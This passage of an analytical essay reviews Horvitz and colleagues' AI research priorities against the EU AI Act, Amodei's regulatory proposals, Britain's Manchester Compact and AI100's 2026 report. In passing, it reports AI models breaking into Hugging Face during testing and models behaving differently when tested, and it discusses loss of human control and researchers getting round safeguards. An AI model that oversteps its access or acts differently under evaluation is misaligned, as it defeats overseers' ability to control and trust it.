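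Marks will help most with content from people who don't intend to deceive anyone. A propagandist can run a freely available model on private computers and omit the marks. If the public gets used to seeing AI content marked, an unmarked fake may become more convincing. Laws against particular kinds of abuse are better suited to the malicious actors in priority 4. The AI Act bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, and the AI Office and other authorities also began enforcing those bans in August.

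Horvitz and colleagues say governments should fight disinformation "while protecting civil liberties", but do not explain how to do both. The two aims can conflict. A provenance record that identifies who filmed a police beating could endanger that person, and a law against false political claims lets officials decide which claims are false.

The EU avoids some of this by requiring disclosure that content is artificial, whether or not the content is true. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* describes one exception, for AI-generated text that a person has reviewed, provided that a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. Newspapers therefore don't have to label every article that a journalist drafted with AI, but the exception is less useful to a dissident publication whose editors cannot safely give their names.

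### Priority 8: Diplomacy

Under priority 8, diplomats would engage with every country, "including authoritarian and autocratic governments", to promote AI safety and protect human rights. They would also seek global norms, including bans on uses of AI that endanger those rights.

The safety case for talking to every government is strong. An engineered pathogen would spread across borders, and an agreement without China would leave out one of the leading AI powers. Authoritarian rulers also have their own reasons to fear a technology they cannot control.

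Agreement on human rights is much harder to reach, because some of these governments use AI to watch their own citizens and a prohibition on such uses would be aimed at them. Democratic negotiators could insist on the prohibition and lose the agreement on safety, or drop it and appear to accept the surveillance. Horvitz and colleagues put both goals in one sentence and do not say which should take priority. Negotiating them separately might be most practical, because progress on safety would not have to wait for agreement on rights.

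Britain's plan for a "Manchester Compact" is the most prominent current attempt at this kind of diplomacy. In September 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. The UK will chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), has since set out four "guardrails" that Burnham wants countries to accept:

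- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These closely resemble the safety half of priority 8. None of them mentions human rights, so China may find them easier to sign. Burnham also said that elected governments should shape AI's future, a principle several G20 members could hardly endorse.

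The Compact is still only a proposal. Chatham House, in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), argues that Britain needs support from both the United States and China. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, will draft standards for discussion. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. Waiting could spare British companies from conflicting rules, but it would leave Britain without an AI law if the talks stall.

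Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that safety limits proposed on those terms are meant to keep their country behind. Amodei also welcomes a US hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a smaller step that requires less trust and is useful to both sides even if they remain rivals.

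### Priority 10: Catastrophic Outcomes

Horvitz and colleagues ask researchers to study possible catastrophes methodically, simulate them, and "red team" them by playing the attacker to find weaknesses. They also call for failsafe designs, constant monitoring and effective oversight. Among the dangers, they specifically name the use of AI-powered protein design to create fast-spreading pathogens, and a course of events that ends in "inescapable dependencies" on AI or an irrevocable loss of human control over it.

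Horvitz has since worked on the first danger. He co-authored *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), which identified weaknesses in existing safeguards against the misuse of AI-designed proteins and helped to strengthen those safeguards.

#### Loss of control in 2017 and 2024

In "AI, people, and society" (2017), Horvitz presented loss of control as a fear that other people held. In "Now, Later, and Lasting" (2024), he and his co-authors themselves list it among the threats that researchers should anticipate. They present it as a possibility and do not say how likely it is, but they no longer treat whether to take it seriously as an open question.

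In 2017, Horvitz wrote of superintelligence and "malevolent AI". The 2024 paper uses neither term and traces the dangers of AI to people's "well-intentioned and malicious uses" of it. On this account, a society could gradually lose control by handing over so many tasks that it could no longer take them back, without any machine turning against it.

The proposed methods changed less. Horvitz and his co-authors again recommend failsafe design and reuse the editorial's word "trajectories". Their main addition is a demand for laws. Horvitz signed the 2024 paper with three others, so that change may not be entirely his.

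#### A legal bar to deployment

Horvitz and colleagues end priority 10 by calling for laws that "preclude deployment" of powerful AI systems that don't meet standards of due diligence. This is their strongest recommendation. Elsewhere they ask people to invest, encourage, incentivize or investigate, and a developer could ignore most of those requests with little consequence. Under such laws, a developer would have to meet a standard before release, and regulators would not need to wait for harm or prove that it was coming.

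The priorities leave the most contentious details open, including which systems count as powerful, whose standard applies and who decides whether a developer has met it. The AI Act and Amodei's proposals for US legislation show two ways to fill these gaps.

| | Horvitz and colleagues | EU AI Act | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | "Powerful" ones | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier models |
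| What standard? | "Due diligence" | Up-to-date testing and reduction of risks, with codes of practice as a guide | No unacceptable risk to the public |
| Who decides? | Not stated | The company first, then the Commission | The government, after tests by its agencies or licensed outsiders |
| At what stage? | Before deployment | Mainly once a model is on the market | Before release, and during training and internal use |

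Article 93 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is weaker than the bar in priority 10, because a company does not need the Commission's approval before release. A company that ignores the Commission's request risks a fine, but the Commission has to find a problem first, and by then the public may have been using the model for months.

The stage at which regulation applies matters because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so a law limited to deployment, as in priority 10, would not have stopped them. The AI Act has a similar gap, since its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The limit to deployment is a serious weakness in the paper's proposal because loss of control,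 one of the dangers the proposal is meant to prevent, could begin inside a laboratory.

As Stanton describes it, Amodei's plan would have companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, but only through a defined process that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions. Outside evaluators would work within each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Amodei also wants limits on how fast capabilities advance, including a waiting period before a much more capable model may be used to help improve its successors. Horvitz and colleagues make no proposals about the pace of these advances.

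Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception of Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic as chilly. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now be willing to cooperate on safety.

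Even a willing legislature would have trouble writing the standard. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to Burnham in which the leaders of the AI Security Institute wrote that no known method can ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. A law that required proof of safety would therefore keep every frontier model off the market, while one that required only the best available tests would let through models that might still behave unpredictably. "Due diligence" suggests the weaker requirement, because the phrase normally describes how much care someone took, so a developer could comply with such a law and still release a dangerous model.

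## Whether short-term and long-term concerns belong on one agenda, and other reactions

The ten priorities range from academic careers to engineered pathogens, and Horvitz and colleagues put them on one list deliberately. They describe a "growing divide" in the field between people who focus on the short-term effects of AI and people who focus on the long-term ones, and they reply that both matter. Spelled out, their argument runs roughly like this:

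- Short-term and long-term concerns are both critically important.
- Work on one kind need not crowd out work on the other.
- The ten recommendations together address both kinds.
- So people who care about AI's effects should pursue them as one agenda.

"Now, Later, and Lasting" says "we think" both short-term and long-term concerns matter, but doesn't defend the claim further. It also never discusses whether work on one would crowd out work on the other, though its argument depends on this. If every dollar for pathogen screening came out of research on bias, a funder could agree that both matter and still have to choose. The claim that the recommendations cover both kinds of concern has some support, since readers can check it against the list. The paper implies that both belong on one agenda by putting them in a single list.

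Instead of making an argument, Horvitz and colleagues quote Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that people can see only a short way ahead but can see "plenty there that needs to be done". The line comes from the last page of his paper on whether machines can think. He had just proposed two ways to start building such machines, with an abstract task such as chess or by giving a machine senses and teaching it English, and he recommended trying both. Trying both approaches fits the 2024 paper, but the quoted line better supports the short-term camp, because a researcher who can't see far ahead might reasonably conclude that planning for distant dangers is wasted effort. Horvitz and his co-authors seem to draw a different lesson. They end by urging action on the "now" and the "soon" to deal with both kinds of issue, which suggests that work on today's problems will also help with those nobody can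 see yet.

That is true of some priorities. A better understanding of models could help a judge question a bail recommendation, and could also help a laboratory notice that a model behaves differently when it is being tested. But watermarks will not help people keep control of a powerful AI system, and simulating a pandemic will not help a programmer who has lost a job. The list covers both short-term and long-term concerns mostly because it contains some items for each. The claim is still true, since the authors say only that the items cover both "collectively", but the same could be said of a list of unrelated projects.

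### Four dimensions in place of two camps

There is a better case for a common agenda, which is that the line between the camps is badly drawn. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that researchers used the two labels inconsistently, sometimes within a single definition. Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions that the labels run together:

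- **Capabilities:** whether the problem comes from current AI or from much more advanced systems.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society are immediate or far in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether the problem is well understood or speculative.
- **Extremity:** whether to consider harms of every size or concentrate on the very largest.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. The first two are about time, while the others are closer to motives, since they help explain why someone chooses one problem over another.

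Two of the dangers that Horvitz and colleagues name show how much the labels hide.

| | Dependence on AI companions | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's chatbots are enough | Today's protein-design tools have already exposed gaps in safeguards; better tools could expose more |
| Impacts | Some may be present now, but changes in how people form relationships could take a generation | An outbreak could come soon, and its effects could last for decades |
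| Certainty | Use is well documented, harm much less so | The gaps are documented, but the likelihood of an attack is unknown |
| Extremity | Probably modest for most users, but spread over a great many people | Possibly millions of deaths |

An attack with an engineered pathogen could happen before anyone knows how growing up with AI companions affects people, even though most people would call pathogens a long-term concern and companions a short-term one. "Now, Later, and Lasting" describes the "deep currents" of priority 9 as "longer-term influences", but companion apps are already on people's phones.

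Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that describing the field as two camps was leading researchers to neglect the long-term effects of current systems. For example, unfair algorithms might make inequality permanent, and apps that depend on personal data might gradually change what people expect to keep private. Prunkl and Whittlestone classified much of their own research as work on such effects. Priority 9 also concerns them, which makes it the best example in the 2024 paper of a concern that a divided field would miss.

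The labels also cause people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that stage.

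Better labels would not end that disagreement, because it also depends on how far people trust estimates of risk. Suppose that one danger has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100 million people, and another is certain to kill 100,000. Both have an expected toll of 100,000 deaths, since 0.001 × 100 million = 100,000. Someone who trusts the one-in-a-thousand estimate may treat the two as equally urgent, while someone who thinks it is mostly a guess will deal with the certain deaths first. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took roughly the second view when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

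Priorities also depend on values. Someone who believes that society should help the worst off first has a reason to work on fairness however likely a catastrophe is. People also disagree about whether those alive today have a stronger claim to help than future generations. The 2024 paper's statement that both kinds of concern are critically important doesn't resolve these disagreements.

People can sometimes cooperate without agreeing on when AI will develop a dangerous ability. They might agree in advance that if testers find that ability in a model, its developer must take certain precautions. Those who expect the ability next year and those who expect it in thirty years can support the same rule, because developers have to do very little until the ability appears. The 2024 paper contains no conditional rules like this, but the audits and reports of new capabilities it recommends would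 provide the information needed to trigger them.

### The crowding-out objection

Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the scholar Kate Crawford, who in 2016 called fears about AI's threat to human existence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

Critics could add that a parliament passes few laws on AI and that officials have limited time to enforce them. A disaster that ends civilisation makes a better story than a biased hiring program, so it may get more attention even where the evidence for it is weaker. The people who lose out, such as wrongly rejected applicants, usually have less influence than the scientists and executives who worry about superintelligence. Some companies may also find it convenient to discuss a future catastrophe because doing so commits them to nothing today.

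Prunkl and Whittlestone reply that nobody has to choose between extreme problems and certain ones, because researchers can look for problems that have high stakes and are close enough to current AI to make progress on. Testing whether a model can break into computer networks is a good example, since it protects people now and prepares testers for more capable models. The total amount of money and attention isn't fixed either, and alarm about one danger may bring new funders into the field. But this reply works only where the two kinds of work overlap, and a regulator with ten inspectors must still decide how many to send to employers and how many to AI laboratories.

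The EU's AI Act shows that short-term and long-term concerns can share one law and still advance at very different speeds. The European Commission is already enforcing the rules on models with systemic risk, while some of the rules on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, will not apply until December 2027. This does not prove that one concern crowded out the other. The delayed rules affect many more organisations, which may be reason enough to give them longer to prepare.

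In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan tried to find a position between the camps in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They think AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They therefore recommend reforming institutions and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

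This supports putting short-term and long-term concerns on one agenda, for a reason Horvitz and his colleagues do not give. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is better protected against both present-day criminals and future AI, so nobody has to predict which will attack first. The argument is weaker for dangers that begin inside AI companies, because they adopt their own models long before anyone else. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, slow change in other organisations did not protect anyone. Kapoor and his co-authors do take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence.

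### Ten priorities without an order

The *Communications of the ACM* web page for "Now, Later, and Lasting" shows no reader comments, but this is poor evidence of how many people read or used the paper. The objections below, about ranking and industry authorship, are based on the limits of the text rather than on published criticism.

"Now, Later, and Lasting" lists ten priorities without ranking them or giving their costs, although calling something a priority normally means doing it before something else. The authors use the verb "prioritize" within three of the ten, for sudden advances in capability, tools that help people work with AI, and possible catastrophes. They ask for deep investment in both priority 1 and priority 9, but don't say which one a research agency should choose if it can fund only one.

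Priority 5 would give scholars better access to AI models, but it doesn't specify who would have to act, what they would have to change, or how an observer could tell whether they had done it. A short proposal can make all three clear. One example is the open letter that 350 researchers and advocates signed in May 2024, a month after the paper appeared, calling for a "safe harbor" for independent research on AI. To find out how easily criminals could misuse a model, researchers often have to get round its safeguards, which breaks the developer's terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit. A safe harbor would protect researchers who follow agreed rules and responsibly report the flaws they find.

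In the authors' defence, they meant the list only to start discussion, and a detailed budget from April 2024 would look dated by now. They may also have had a tactical reason for not ranking deep currents against catastrophic outcomes, since doing so would have reopened the quarrel that the paper was meant to calm. But this means they kept their agenda united partly by avoiding the choices that divide people. The list is sound as a set of topics to discuss, but it isn't enough for anyone who has to allocate money.

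### Company officers and their own oversight

When they co-wrote the paper, Horvitz was Microsoft's Chief Scientific Officer and Peter Stone was an executive at Sony. Companies like theirs would have to follow the rules the paper recommends, so a reader may suspect that the two men shaped the agenda for oversight of their own employers.

Some of the wording certainly suits industry. Priority 2 only encourages companies to share what they know, and priority 5 leaves open who would pay for universities' access to models. Horvitz and colleagues also leave out military uses and surveillance, areas in which large technology companies have government customers. Nothing in the paper indicates why, and a two-page article has to leave out a great deal.

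There are good reasons to doubt this suspicion. The authors state their affiliations. Vincent Conitzer and Sheila McIlraith were academics, and Stone was a professor as well as an executive. Most importantly, the paper calls for binding law, including the bar on deployment in priority 10, whereas an executive who only wanted to protect a company from regulation would have recommended only best practices.

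That last answer is not quite conclusive, because regulation can benefit a large company. Microsoft can afford lawyers, auditors and months of testing much more easily than a start-up can, and an expensive standard might protect it from competition. That depends on who writes the standard and whether smaller developers can meet it, both of which the paper leaves open. The objection is a good reason to have people without a stake in the industry fill in the details, but it does not show that any of the ten priorities is mistaken.

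### AI100's third report

AI100 returned to many of the same subjects in November 2026. Constantin's *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (2026) lists Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker among the members of Michael Wooldridge's panel of twelve. Smith explains that the panel answered twelve standing questions and compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments. The panel was not reviewing the 2024 paper, but the two are connected through McIlraith, who chairs the standing committee that commissioned the report. Any overlap is therefore only modest evidence that outsiders would have chosen the same subjects.

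The panel's twelve main findings touch on most of the ten priorities:

- **Disinformation:** AI-generated pictures and recordings have ended the assumption that photographs, audio and video are trustworthy evidence. This goes beyond the deceptive fakes of priority 4, because people may now also doubt genuine recordings.
- **Jobs and economy:** AI is already transforming software development, mathematics and the creative industries. idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026) adds the panel's warning that other fields which think themselves immune may soon change fundamentally. Yet the panel could not find AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) calls the evidence on work contested. That supports the monitoring in priority 7.
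- **Resources:** The panel is concerned about access to advanced AI, but mainly because a few American and Chinese organisations develop it. Priority 5 is about universities.
- **Safety, equity and catastrophe:** A single finding covers both the emergence of risks that once seemed like science fiction and the growing need for attention to existing ethical concerns. The panel evidently sees no need to choose between them.

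The panel's main findings omit three subjects that the ten priorities cover: the loss of academics to industry, dependence on AI companions, and the scientific understanding of models. The panel does have a finding on science, but it is about what AI does for other fields. The panel also gives separate findings to cybersecurity, military AI, and the huge investment in data centres, which strains supplies of energy and fresh water. None of these is a separate item among the ten priorities, and the last would be an awkward subject for a company that builds data centres.

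The panel also warns of limits to "scaling", the practice of building AI with ever more data and computing power. According to Constantin, the panel thinks new high-quality data is running short and the computing power for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for a model to reason before it answers.

This does not mean that AI is about to slow down. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), published some months earlier, found that progress was accelerating, with scores on one prominent coding test rising from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. On 20 November 2026, ten days after the panel's report, the testing organisation METR reported that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes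 a skilled person, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. So if the older method is reaching its limits, developers have found other ways to keep improving their models. The panel allows for this, and expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

The change of method matters for the legal bar in priority 10. Legislators have to define which systems count as powerful, and the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if training it took more than a certain amount of computing power. A smaller model that reasons for longer could fall below such a threshold and still be dangerous.

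The panel found that AI governance rules are fragmented, that governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security, and that states agree on little about how governance should develop. These findings are discouraging for priority 8. A government that sees AI as a source of military advantage has reasons to hide what its models can do, particularly from the authoritarian states that Horvitz and colleagues want diplomats to engage.

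The panel also found that the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy AI, though AI affects billions of people. Horvitz and colleagues want advice from "a diverse range of experts" and cooperation among "stakeholders", but none of their ten priorities gives citizens a part in decisions. Some citizens have taken part through ballot measures. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 such measures in early November 2026.
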